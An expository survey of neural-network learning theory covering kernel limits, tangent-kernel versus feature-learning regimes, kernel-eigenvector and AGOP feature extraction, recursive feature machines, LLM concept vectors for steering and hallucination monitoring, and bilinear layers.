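A method that fits the coefficients separately doesn't use the fact that the target depends only on u·x. Each example supplies one equation, so with fewer than 171,700 examples, many different cubics fit the data perfectly. A neuron first computes w·x, so if training turns w toward u, it then only has to fit a curve in one variable. Random weights rarely point close to u. In 100 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and u is typically about 0.1 in size, and only about one random direction in 20 million lies within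 60 degrees of u.

*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) proves limits on what a broad class of kernel methods can learn from a given number of examples. The proof assumes that the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and that the kernel is rotation-invariant, meaning its value doesn't change when both inputs rotate together. The tangent kernel of an infinitely wide, fully connected network of any depth is rotation-invariant, given the usual random starting weights. With fewer than about d² examples, a method using such a kernel can do no better than the best linear function of the inputs. With fewer than about d³, it can do no better than the best quadratic, and so on for higher degrees. These limits hold as d grows large and leave out constant factors.

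One example is x₁³ − 3x₁, which has almost no overlap with any linear or quadratic function. With d inputs, a rotation-invariant kernel can't beat a constant guess on this target until it has on the order of d³ examples, or a million when d is 100. The plain cube, x₁³, is easier because it equals 3x₁ + (x₁³ − 3x₁), and for normally distributed inputs the linear part accounts for 60% of its variance. With more than about d examples but fewer than about d³, a standard kernel method would learn that 60% and miss the rest.

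Simulations with 30 and 50 inputs agree with the theory. The target was a sum of cubics like the one above, one for each input. A model using the tangent features of a random network did no better than a constant guess. Ghorbani and colleagues then placed the first-layer weights along the input axes, which they could do only because they knew the target. With those weights fixed, fitting only the final weights gave a much lower error. A weighted sum of frozen features can therefore represent this target well, but only if the features point in useful directions.

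Frozen features do poorly even when the target is a single neuron, σ(w·x). Ghorbani and colleagues cite an earlier proof that gradient descent on a one-neuron network can learn such a target from roughly d·log d examples, under technical conditions on σ. A rotation-invariant kernel still has substantial error with any fixed power of d examples. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) proves that for any set of random features, there is a neuron they approximate badly unless the number of features or the size of the final weights grows exponentially with d. The paper also proves that random features can learn low-degree polynomials, although the required network size grows exponentially with the degree.

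These theorems probably overstate the disadvantage of kernels on real data. Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, and Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that if data lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, the number of random features needed may depend on the subspace's dimension instead of d. The kernels of convolutional networks are not rotation-invariant either. A kernel method can also avoid these limits by re-estimating the relevant directions between fits, as recursive feature machines do, but then its features are no longer fixed.

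### How gradient descent finds the direction

*Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) proves that a network with one hidden layer can learn from far fewer examples than a fixed kernel needs. Each example has d inputs, drawn independently from a normal distribution, and the target is a polynomial of degree p in r hidden directions, plus noise. The network needs on the order of d²r + drᵖ examples. For a cubic in one direction among 100 inputs, that is 10,100 examples, compared with a million for the kernel. Both figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, because the theorems omit constants and some smaller factors.

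The first gradient step produces the saving. Let H be the matrix of the target's second derivatives, averaged over all inputs. The network's output is zero before training, and the first step moves each neuron's weights w by an amount proportional to Hw, plus smaller terms. If the target depends only on u·x, then H is a multiple of uuᵀ, so Hw lies along u and every neuron turns toward u or directly away from it. The procedure then freezes the first layer and fits the final weights. This is again a random-features method, but the features are now nearly functions of u·x alone.

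This argument requires H to have rank r, so that the gradients cover all the hidden directions. The cube (u·x)³ doesn't meet this requirement, because its second derivative along u is 6u·x, which averages to zero. Adding the quadratic term (u·x)² raises the average to 2, so the sum does meet it.

The condition on H matters for more than the proof. Damian and colleagues construct polynomials in one direction that violate it, and argue that gradient-based training needs at least about d^(p/2) examples to learn them. For a cubic in 100 inputs, this lower bound is only 1,000 examples, far below the million for the kernel, so a network might still have a large advantage on these targets. The argument is partly heuristic because it treats random sampling errors as if an adversary had chosen them.

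The training procedure also differs from ordinary training. It first subtracts the best linear fit from the targets. It then takes one large step on the first layer, which also erases the starting weights. After that, it draws new random constants and trains only the final layer.

In an experiment with 10 inputs, Damian and colleagues used a target that depended on one direction, with its variance split equally between a quadratic and a quartic part. Their procedure learned both parts, while random features and tangent features learned only the quadratic part, so half of their original error remained.

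The learned direction also helps with other tasks. Damian and colleagues trained a network on a target with a quadratic part, then refitted only its final weights to a pure cubic in the same direction, one of the hard cases above. If the network had trained on at least about d² examples of the first task, it could make progress on the cubic from a small number of examples that did not grow with d. With too few first-task examples, it needed about d³. Their theorem shows that such a second task generally takes roughly rᵖ examples, regardless of the number of inputs.

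### One large step

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, calculate how much one gradient step on the first layer can achieve when data are scarcer. They then fit the final weights on fresh examples. The numbers of inputs (d), examples and neurons grow in proportion, so there are far fewer than d² examples, and fixed rotation-invariant kernels can learn only the linear part of a target. The target is a function of one direction and must have a linear part.

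The step shifts all the neurons along nearly the same direction. This direction comes from the correlation between inputs and targets, so it carries information about u. After a small step, which barely changes any individual weight, the features are better than the original random ones but still cannot beat the best linear function. A large step, bigger by a factor of about the square root of the number of neurons, changes the features by about as much as their starting size. For some targets, the error then drops below the limit for fixed kernels. For example, if the nonlinearity and the target curve are both the S-shaped function erf, the error shrinks in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of examples.

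Ba and colleagues prove this advantage only for certain pairs of nonlinearity and target, and they expect most targets to need more than one step. Their network learns the direction from the target's linear part, while the procedure of Damian and colleagues uses the quadratic part. The target x₁³ − 3x₁ depends on only one input, but its Hermite expansion has neither part, so neither theorem guarantees an improvement for it.

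### Infinite width with features that move

Very wide networks are lazy only under some scalings. The earlier lazy network, f(x) = (1/√m)·Σ aᵢReLU(wᵢx), could raise its output from 0 to 5x by moving each wᵢ 1/√m from its initial value of 2. If we change the factor in front of the sum to 1/m, the same change in output requires each wᵢ to move by 1 and each aᵢ by 2, however wide the network is. For an input of 1, half the activations rise from 2 to 3 and the other half fall to 1. The tangent kernel, multiplied by m to remove the effect of width, doubles from 5xz to 10xz.

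Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extend this idea to deep networks. They consider every way of scaling the weights, their starting sizes and the learning rate by powers of the width. Some scalings make values in the network explode, and others prevent the output from changing. They prove that under every other scaling, as width grows, either the last hidden layer's activations change by an amount that does not vanish, or the network trains exactly as a model with a fixed kernel would. The proof covers two smooth nonlinearities, one of which can approximate ReLU as closely as desired, and a number of training steps that does not grow with width.

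The default scaling in common software leads to the fixed-kernel outcome, because at large widths it is stable only with a learning rate that shrinks in proportion to 1/width. Yang and Hu propose a different scaling, the maximal update parametrization, which lets every layer change as much as possible without exploding. They computed its infinite-width limit for two tasks, learning word embeddings and recognising handwritten characters from a few examples of each. On both tasks, this limit did better than the fixed-kernel limits and finite networks, and the finite networks approached it as they grew wider. In the word task, the new scaling's limit separated the embeddings of American cities and states into two groups, while in the tangent-kernel limit they remained essentially random.

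### Can tangent-kernel models learn features?

AI alignment researchers have disagreed about what the tangent-kernel limit implies. Some argue that models in this limit cannot learn features. Since no neuron's response changes during training, a neuron that detects cars would have to be present in the random starting network, which is very unlikely.

Yang and Hu also point to transfer learning, which means reusing a trained network for a new task. A common method keeps the trained features and fits new final weights. They note that the result depends only on the kernel of the features, so if training has not changed that kernel, it has not helped with the new task. They prove that the same holds if we attach a new final layer and retrain the entire network.

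The result also holds for more than one training step, as long as the number of steps stays fixed while the width grows. Sceptics were therefore wrong to object, in their first replies, that the argument considered only one step.

A better reply is that features may be combinations of many neurons, and a combination can change substantially even if each neuron barely does. In the lazy network above, with 10,000 neurons and an input of 1, every activation starts at 2 and moves by 0.01, up or down according to the sign of aᵢ. Along a random direction in activation space, the change is about 0.01. But along the direction of the final layer's initial weights, the small changes add up, and the activation moves from 0 to 1. So it is wrong to say that nothing inside a lazy network changes.

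This still does little to help transfer learning. The average squared activation in the example rises only from 4 to 4.0001, so the kernel barely changes, and fitting new final weights to these activations would gain almost nothing. The network's output already used the combination that changed, so that combination offers a new task little beyond the old output.

If we keep the old final layer, pretraining can still help by providing a better starting point, but only to the extent that the old and new tasks require similar outputs. If the new target is the old one with its sign reversed, the model starts further from the answer than if it had started at zero. In the handwriting task, where Yang and Hu did keep the final layer, the tangent-kernel limit still did much worse than the feature-learning limit.

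The participants agreed that tangent-kernel models can approximate any continuous function when the number of inputs is fixed. One of them suspected that the models would still need far too many examples to learn some simple functions. Ghorbani and colleagues proved this for low-degree polynomials such as x₁³ − 3x₁, at least when the network is fully connected and the inputs are evenly spread.

The tangent kernel predicted about as well as real networks on simple tasks, but not on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Damian and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison in which the kernel lost more than 20% in test accuracy relative to a deep network trained with the best regularisation of the time. This weakens another argument for the kernel, that it must capture most of what matters about real networks because it predicts about as well as they do.

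The claim that tangent-kernel models cannot learn features is therefore true only in a narrow sense. In the infinite-width limit, training does not make a network's features more useful for later tasks. The claim does not extend to finite networks, whose kernels often change a great deal during training.

### Learned features without names

A learned feature can greatly reduce the number of examples needed without being one that people can name. Suppose a target depends on two hidden directions, one tracking a person's age and the other income. The first step of Damian and colleagues' procedure moves each neuron's weights into the plane of these two directions, but at different angles for different neurons. Damian and colleagues compare the result to random features confined to the plane. With 100 inputs, training has removed 98 irrelevant dimensions, so the network needs fewer examples,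 but most neurons respond to a mixture of age and income.

The target does not determine the two axes either, because changing the polynomial can compensate for any invertible mixing of the two directions. A single hidden direction avoids this problem, but it may still combine all 100 inputs in proportions that have no familiar name.

Theorists understand feature learning much better than they did in 2018, but not completely. Simon and colleagues report in their 2026 review that it is widely accepted that infinitely wide networks can learn features. Researchers still disagree about how to define feature learning, although they all agree that it at least requires the hidden activations to change.

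In one experiment, a network of 200 neurons learned to imitate a network with three. When its output was multiplied by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three target neurons, which is feature learning. When its output was multiplied by 30, the error still fell but the weights hardly moved, which is lazy training. Both kinds of training can therefore occur in a network of finite width, and changing the output multiplier can switch the network between them.

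The theory also helps engineers tune large networks. Under the maximal update parametrization, the best learning rate stays nearly constant as networks get wider, so engineers can tune it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Simon and colleagues caution that the infinite-width theory does not fully explain why this works so well, because the width of real models is much smaller than the size of their datasets. Many theorists assume that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations of infinite ones, but nobody has yet made that idea precise or proved it.

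Researchers can now solve several models that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their parameters, including networks that learn functions of a few hidden directions. Each model covers only part of what real networks do, and most rely on simplified data such as Gaussian inputs. Simon and colleagues see no unified theory yet, and they expect a mathematical theory of training to be too low-level to explain what features mean without help from interpretability research.

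## Can features be recovered from the kernel of a trained network?

If training changes a network's kernel, the trained kernel should contain some trace of what the network learned. But a kernel determines its features only up to a rotation, so reading features from it requires choosing a rotation. The usual choice is the eigenvectors of the Gram matrix. Lin tests whether the eigenvectors of the empirical tangent kernel match features that people specified independently, starting with two small arithmetic networks and ending with a language model.

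### How an eigenvector becomes a feature

An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix merely rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Suppose a dataset has four photographs with this Gram matrix:

| | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Car 1 | Car 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Car 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Car 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Multiplying the matrix by the vector (1, 1, −1, −1) gives (3, 3, −3, −3), so the vector is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. It assigns 1 to each cat photograph and −1 to each car photograph, so an obvious name for it is "cat rather than car".

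The score extends to new inputs. For an eigenvector ψ, Lin defines

F(x) = ψ₁K(x₁, x) + … + ψₙK(xₙ, x),

where x₁, …, xₙ are the inputs in the dataset. If a new photograph has kernel values of 2, 2, 1 and 1 with the four above, its score is 2 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 2, which puts it on the cats' side. For Cat 1 the formula gives 3, its original score times the eigenvalue.

The other eigenvalues are 7, for the list (1, 1, 1, 1), and 1, which occurs twice. The lists (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) both have eigenvalue 1, and so does any mixture of them, such as (1, −1, 1, −1). When eigenvalues are equal, the matrix determines only the space that their eigenvectors span, so the rotational ambiguity returns within that space.

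In the tangent kernel, a large eigenvalue means that small parameter changes can raise the output on inputs with positive scores in the corresponding eigenvector while lowering it on inputs with negative scores. Lin conjectures that the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues track features that people can interpret. A network with several outputs has a kernel for every pair of outputs, so she either takes one output at a time or stacks all the kernels into one large matrix. She also computes separate kernels from the parameters of individual layers.

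Lin cites two 2022 papers, one by Loo and colleagues and one by Tsilivis and Kempe, that visualised kernel eigenvectors in small image models to study adversarial training (training on inputs designed to fool the network). She also cites work showing that the kernel aligns with a network's training targets. Lin herself tests whether the kernel aligns with features inside the network, by comparing it with lists of features drawn up without it.

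### A network that adds on a clock face

The first network adds two numbers from 0 to 28 modulo 29, so a sum of 29 counts as 0. A pair (a, b) enters as two lists of 29 entries, each with a 1 at the number's position and 0 everywhere else. A hidden layer of 512 neurons squares its weighted sums, and a final layer scores the 29 possible answers. Lin trains the network on 70% of the 841 pairs. It first learns these pairs while still getting the others wrong. Between about epochs 75 and 100, its accuracy on the others rises to 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

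This network makes a good test because Gromov worked out its solution in 2023. After training, the hidden layer's weighted sums contain waves such as cos(2πka/29) and cos(2πkb/29), where the frequency k runs from 1 to 14. Squaring these sums produces waves in a + b and a − b. In the final layer, the waves in a + b reinforce each other at the correct answer and cancel elsewhere. The features therefore form four families, for a, b, a + b and a − b. Each family has 28 features, a cosine and a sine at each frequency.

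The eigenvalues of the trained kernel fall into two blocks of 56, with a sharp drop after each, so each block can span exactly two families of 28 features. Lin measures the match by summing the squared inner products between a block's eigenvectors and a family's features, all scaled to length 1. The total is 28 if the block's eigenvectors span the whole family, and about 1.8 for random vectors. It is 27.54 for the upper block and the waves in a, and 26.53 for the lower block and the waves in a + b. The waves in b also belong to the upper block, and those in a − b to the lower one.

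The matches are almost perfect, but they hold for whole spaces, not individual waves. Any function of a that averages to zero is a weighted sum of the 28 waves in a, so the upper block would match a list of features such as "a is 7" and "a is 12" just as well, once their averages were subtracted. The overlap shows that the kernel separates information about the individual inputs from information about their sum and difference, but it gives no reason to prefer waves as the description.

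### A match that was there before training

The upper block matches the waves in a and b before training starts, while the lower block comes to match its families only during training.

Lin traces this to the encoding of the inputs. The first-layer part of the kernel contains the factor x·z, which counts how many numbers two pairs have in common in the same position. For a very wide layer with random weights, the first-layer kernel works out as proportional to (x·z)², which is 4 for a pair with itself, 1 for two pairs that share one number, and 0 otherwise. Its eigenvalues are easy to calculate:

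| Functions of (a, b) | How many | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 60 |
| Functions of a alone or b alone, averaging zero | 56 | 31 |
| Everything else | 784 | 2 |

The block of 56 appears without any training. The starting kernel does not depend on the answers, so the block would also appear if the task were multiplication or if the answers were random. To show that a network learned a named feature, one therefore has to check the kernel before training as well as match the feature to the trained kernel.

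The check can also miss learning. Training turns the random first-layer weights into waves, but the upper block spans nearly the same space before and after training, so its overlap scores barely change.

The lower block is better evidence. Its overlap with the waves in a + b starts small and rises smoothly, fastest around the onset of grokking. But these waves are functions of the target, a + b modulo 29, and Atanasov and colleagues and Baratin and colleagues had already shown in 2021 that kernels can align with targets during training. The waves in a − b are stronger evidence because the output does not depend on a − b. They are by-products of squaring that cancel in the final layer, so a match with them means that the kernel reflects an intermediate step of the computation as well as its result.

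### A one-layer transformer

Lin's second network is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind most language models, and it does the same task. Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that such a network uses waves at only a few frequencies, which vary with the random starting weights. In Lin's main run, the frequencies were 1 and 12. The transformer is a stricter test because a space spanned by waves at two particular frequencies does not contain features like "a is 7".

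The layers' kernels differ in size by orders of magnitude, so Lin analyses each layer separately. With two frequencies, a perfect overlap is 4, and random vectors give overlaps between 0.10 and 0.16. The top five eigenvectors for the attention layer's output weights had an overlap of 3.86 with features that add a wave in a to the same wave in b. The top five for the final weights had an overlap of 3.97 with the waves in a + b.

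Four further runs gave less clear results. Two used four frequencies, one used three and one used two, and their accuracy on unseen pairs ranged from 67% to 100% when training stopped. In 22 of 24 comparisons, the eigenvectors still captured more than half of the family that Lin expected from the main run. The match was close to perfect mainly in the run with two frequencies, which reached 100% accuracy, although one layer in that run also mixed two families.

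For some layers, the tangent kernel contains no information beyond the activations. The gradient entries for the final weights are the last layer's activations, so the kernel for those weights is the activations' Gram matrix. Its eigenvectors are what principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of finding the directions in which data vary most, would find from those activations without first subtracting the mean. Lin shows that, for the output weights of the hidden layer, the kernel is the hidden neurons' Gram matrix multiplied by a fixed factor for each pair of outputs. The 3.97 is therefore a property of the network's activations and can be found without computing a gradient.

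### Grammar in a language model

In a deep network, the kernel of an early layer also depends on how later layers use its output, so it can differ from any kernel computed from the activations alone. Lin's third experiment uses Gemma-3-270M, a small 18-layer language model from Google. She took 1,024 passages of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with 128 for each of eight parts of speech. In each passage, both the actual next word and the model's prediction had the chosen part of speech. An automatic tagger supplied these labels and six finer ones, such as past tense.

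At each layer, Lin computed the top 25 eigenvectors for one group of weights, using an algorithm that never has to store the kernel. For each grammatical feature, she picked the best-matching eigenvector from any layer on half of the passages and tested it on the other half. She did the same with the top 25 principal components of each layer's activations. The score is the probability that a random passage with the feature ranks above a random passage without it, so guessing scores 0.5. These are some of the results:

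| Feature of the next word | Tangent kernel | PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitive verb | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Noun | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Verb | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Past tense | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Plural | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Determiner ("the", "my") | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Third person | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The kernel had a small but fairly consistent advantage. It did better on 13 of the 14 features, by about 0.03 on average, and in 36 of 41 comparisons across three more random draws of passages.

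The source of the advantage is less clear. The labels describe the word the model is about to predict, which favors the tangent kernel because it weights directions by their effect on the prediction and PCA does not. The two methods also used different activations. Lin applied PCA to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, whereas the kernel for her chosen weights depends on the hidden neurons that feed into those weights. Applying PCA to those neurons would have separated the effect of the gradients from the effect of the location. Lin also notes that her results are correlational, since she did not test whether altering an eigenvector's direction changes the model's behavior.

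### Which directions the output depends on

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and Belkin, with various colleagues, have developed a different way of extracting features from gradients. The tangent kernel uses the gradient with respect to the parameters. They use the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓf(x), which lists how fast the output changes as each input changes. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is the matrix

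G = (1/n)·Σ ∇ₓf(xᵢ)∇ₓf(xᵢ)ᵀ,

with the sum running over n data points. As *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) explains, a diagonal entry is the average squared gradient for one input, and an off-diagonal entry measures how similar the gradients for two inputs are. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions to which the output is most sensitive.

The two-room network f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) provides a simple example. Its gradient is (1, −1) when the first room is warmer and (−1, 1) when the second is. If both cases are equally common, the average gradient is zero, which would wrongly suggest that temperature doesn't matter. The outer product is the same in both cases, so

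G = [1, −1; −1, 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The top eigenvector points along (1, −1), the direction of the temperature gap. The other eigenvalue is zero, because warming both rooms equally leaves the output unchanged.

*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) proposes that this matrix predicts a trained layer's weights. Its Deep Neural Feature Ansatz is the conjecture that, if W is a layer's weight matrix, WᵀW is proportional to the AGOP of the rest of the network with respect to that layer's input. In the two-room network, W has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so WᵀW is 2G.

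The evidence consists mainly of correlations. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks, and the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. On four tasks that involved classifying photographs of faces, for example by whether the person was smiling, the correlation for the first layer was at least 0.97. They also proved the conjecture in some simplified settings, such as training only the first layer, from zero weights, on a single example.

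Part of this agreement follows from the chain rule. If f(x) = g(Wx), then ∇ₓf = Wᵀ∇g, so G = WᵀBW, where B is the AGOP of g. The weights therefore appear on both sides of the comparison, whether or not the network has learned anything. The conjecture holds exactly if B is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that the output is equally sensitive to every neuron and the sensitivities are uncorrelated. One theorem by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, which assumes normally distributed inputs and random later layers of infinite width, holds for any first-layer weights, including untrained ones. A high correlation by itself therefore doesn't prove that the network has learned features, for much the same reason that Lin's upper block doesn't.

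WᵀW shows which input directions a layer amplifies but not how the layer divides them among its neurons, because rotating the layer's weighted sums changes that division but leaves WᵀW unchanged.

### Recursive feature machines

The AGOP needs only a function with gradients, so it also works for kernel machines. Radhakrishnan and colleagues use it to let a kernel machine learn features. They call the resulting algorithm a recursive feature machine (RFM). It uses a kernel such as

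K_M(x, z) = exp(−γ·√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z))),

in which γ is a positive constant and the matrix M determines how much each direction counts toward the distance between two inputs. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Set M to the identity matrix, so that the distance is the ordinary one.
2. Fit a kernel machine to the training data.
3. Compute the AGOP of the fitted function and make it the new M.
4. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

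Suppose a kernel machine has learned the two-room function well enough for its AGOP to be close to G. With M = G, the squared distance between two inputs is the squared difference between their signed temperature gaps. A pair of rooms at 21 and 18 degrees is then at distance zero from a pair at 11 and 8 degrees, although the Euclidean distance between them is about 14. The kernel machine can therefore apply what it learned from one pair to the other.

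On the 121 tabular tasks, recursive feature machines averaged 85.4% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the same type of kernel without learned features, 82.7% for the infinite-width tangent kernel and 79.4% for ordinary neural networks. On 12 face-classification tasks, the top eigenvector of M had a correlation above 0.99 with the top eigenvector of WᵀW in the first layer of a neural network. A kernel method can thus find much the same main direction as a neural network without training one.

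### Modular arithmetic without a network

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, applied recursive feature machines to modular arithmetic with numbers from 0 to 60. Their M is the square root of the AGOP, and one of their two kernels is (xᵀMz)². When M is the identity, this becomes (x·z)², which gives the same pattern of 4, 1 and 0 as Lin's untrained network. This kernel fits the training pairs perfectly but gets almost none of the others right. The similarity it measures doesn't help with addition, because two different pairs that share a number in the same position never have the same sum. This confirms that the features behind Lin's upper block cannot solve the task by themselves.

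When the steps were repeated, test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose sharply to 100% for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Training error was zero in every round and the method does not use gradient descent on weights, so grokking requires neither a falling training error nor gradient descent. M did change, developing a pattern while test accuracy was still flat.

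For addition and subtraction, the part of M that links the first number to the second has stripes, because each entry depends only on the difference between its row and column numbers, or in some cases only on their sum, modulo 61. Mathematicians call a matrix of the first type circulant. Its eigenvectors are waves, so multiplying the inputs by it amounts to splitting them into waves and weighting each frequency separately. Mallinar and colleagues prove that a kernel machine with suitable circulant features computes modular subtraction by the wave-based method that earlier researchers had attributed to neural networks. The proof assumes a separate matrix for each possible answer and training on every pair, so it does not cover the experiments.

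For multiplication and division, M had no obvious structure until Mallinar and colleagues reordered its rows and columns by successive powers of 2 modulo 61 (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 3, 6 and so on). Multiplying by 2 moves each number one place along this list, so multiplication becomes addition of positions, and the stripes appear. M already contained the solution before the reordering, but recognising it took a fact from group theory, and someone who didn't already suspect the answer could easily have taken M for noise.

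Neural networks trained on the same tasks had similar patterns. The correlation between WᵀW and the square root of the AGOP ranged from 0.92 for multiplication to 0.96 for addition. In another experiment, Mallinar and colleagues penalised the sum of the AGOP's diagonal entries during training. Networks that otherwise failed to grok did grok with this penalty, as they did with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. This supports the conjecture better than a correlation does, because it tests the effect of changing the AGOP directly during training.

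The particular numbers in the stripes did not matter. Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs with random circulant matrices, and an ordinary kernel machine on these inputs did better than the recursive feature machine, which had to learn its features. Neural networks trained on 17.5% of the pairs reached full accuracy within several hundred epochs when the inputs were transformed, but had not reached it after 3,000 epochs when they weren't. We can name a symmetry of the whole matrix here, but its individual entries have no meaning of their own.

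Recursive feature machines and neural networks are not interchangeable, even on mathematical tasks. *K-Inverse-RFM* proposes a modified recursive feature machine to close a gap between the two on tasks with corrupted data.

### Concept vectors in large models

In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) use the same algorithm to look for a chosen concept inside a language model. They run labelled prompts through the model, where the label might be whether a text contains a made-up fact. At each layer, they record the activations and train a recursive feature machine to predict the label from them. The top eigenvector of its AGOP is the concept vector for that layer. The method can work with as few as 64 labelled prompts.

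To monitor a model with concept vectors, one measures how far a new activation extends along the concept vectors of all layers and feeds the results to a final classifier. To steer a model, one adds a multiple of a concept vector to the activations while the model generates text. Beaglehole and colleagues steered models toward particular human languages, programming languages, scientific subjects and poetic styles, as well as combinations of concepts.

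They tested monitoring on several benchmarks for hallucinations, false statements that a model makes up. The table shows accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open model with 8 billion parameters. The first three columns combine all layers and use the same method for the layers and the final classifier. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, was prompted to judge the text.

| Benchmark | Recursive feature machine | Linear regression | Logistic regression | GPT-4o |
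|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 93.8% | 92.9% | 93.5% | 65.2% |
| HaluEval (general) | 83.7% | 84.0% | 81.8% | 65.2% |
| FAVA | 68.4% | 66.1% | 61.4% | 66.9% |
| HaluEval-Wild | 64.5% | 63.7% | 66.7% | 46.2% |

The large gap is between GPT-4o and the methods that read activations. That comparison is uneven because those methods had trained on labelled examples from the benchmarks, about 12,000 for HaluEval. The recursive feature machine performs much like simple linear methods, and the margins of error on FAVA and HaluEval-Wild are four points or more. The results therefore show that activations contain usable information about hallucinations, but not that the AGOP is needed to extract it.

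In February 2026, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Boix-Adserà and Belkin published a larger study, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, in *Science*. It covered 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, personas, experts in academic fields and "topophiles", or people who love a particular place. MIT News quotes Radhakrishnan as saying that language models contain these concepts but do not actively expose all of them.

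The number of the 512 concepts that can be found depends heavily on the details of the search. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) make the concept vectors by asking the model for its thoughts on 400 general statements. In half of the prompts, they first tell the model to act as, for example, someone afraid of marriage. The algorithm then searches for the direction that best separates the two halves, using the activation at one token near the end of the prompt.

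When Davarmanesh and colleagues used the same token as the *Science* study, they could steer Llama-3.1-8B toward 49.3% of the concepts. Using a different formatting token two places earlier raised the success rate for fears from about 10% to 75%, but lowered it for moods from 99% to 73%. Choosing the token that attended most to the added instruction at each layer raised the overall rate to 78.2%. Changing the training labels and the choice of layers as well raised it to about 95%. Other extraction methods, including plain differences between averages, were similarly sensitive to the choice of token.

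A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept. The strength of the evidence from a successful search depends on the test. Each activation in Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, so a linear rule can fit almost any labelling of 400 prompts, even a random one. Finding a vector that separates the training prompts therefore means little. Steering is a much better test, because adding the vector has to change the model's answers to new prompts in the intended way. But even when it does, the model might never use that direction on ordinary text. Steering also adds the same vector for every prompt, and UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements* lists adapting it to specific inputs among the next steps.

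### Features that nobody chose in advance

Most of these tests start from a feature that is already known. Lin used Gromov's waves and a grammar tagger, and each concept vector starts from a written instruction. Such tests can show that a method finds a known feature, but not how many of its other outputs are meaningful. The Gemma experiment compared each grammatical feature with 450 eigenvectors, 25 from each of 18 layers. The scores describe only the best match, so they don't show what most of the other eigenvectors track.

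Lin also tried naming eigenvectors without labels, by reading the highest-scoring passages. For one eigenvector in layer 15, the next word was a noun in all of the top 20 passages, counting one proper name, so she calls it a noun mode. But 14 of those passages end in "the". "The next word is a noun" and "the last word was 'the'" both fit most of the list, and the top passages alone are not enough to choose between them. Scoring passages in which a noun follows a word other than "the", or an adjective follows "the", would distinguish the two interpretations.

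Radhakrishnan and colleagues came closer to a real discovery with a network that was 90.8% accurate at detecting lipstick in photographs of faces. They expected the network to depend on the mouth, but the diagonal of its AGOP, which gives its sensitivity to each pixel, was largest around the eyes. They tested this by editing the photographs. Giving everyone the same person's lips lowered accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2 points, to a little above chance.

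Nobody had proposed the eyes as a candidate feature, and the edits confirmed that they mattered. This discovery was possible because each input was a pixel with a known position in the picture. The coordinates of a language model's activations have no such labels, so the AGOP would give a direction that someone would still have to interpret. Even for the faces, the AGOP locates the feature without fully describing it. Eye make-up is a plausible explanation, since people who wear lipstick often wear it too, but testing this would require photographs in which lipstick and eye make-up vary independently.

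## Can a network's weights be written out as a polynomial?

Kernel eigenvectors and average gradient outer products depend on a dataset as well as on the network. If a network's only nonlinear operation is multiplication, we can find an expansion without any data. Multiplying out the weights gives a polynomial that equals the network's output on every input.

Few deployed networks have this form, but many come close. Most current language models contain gated linear units, layers that compute two sets of weighted sums, pass one set through a nonlinearity and multiply the two sets entry by entry. Leaving out the nonlinearity gives a bilinear layer,

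g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx),

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries of two lists.

### From weights to squared projections

Take one neuron in this layer, with weights w from the first matrix and v from the second. Its output is

(w·x)(v·x) = Σ wᵢvⱼxᵢxⱼ,

with the sum running over all pairs of inputs. Since xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are the same number, we can share their total coefficient equally between them. This gives a symmetric matrix Q with entries (wᵢvⱼ + wⱼvᵢ)/2, and the neuron's output is xᵀQx. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, call Q an interaction matrix. If an output of the network is a weighted sum of neurons, its interaction matrix is the same weighted sum of theirs. Appending a constant 1 to the input also allows linear and constant terms.

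A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d and perpendicular eigenvectors e₁, …, e_d, which we can scale to length 1. In terms of these,

xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁·x)² + … + λ_d(e_d·x)².

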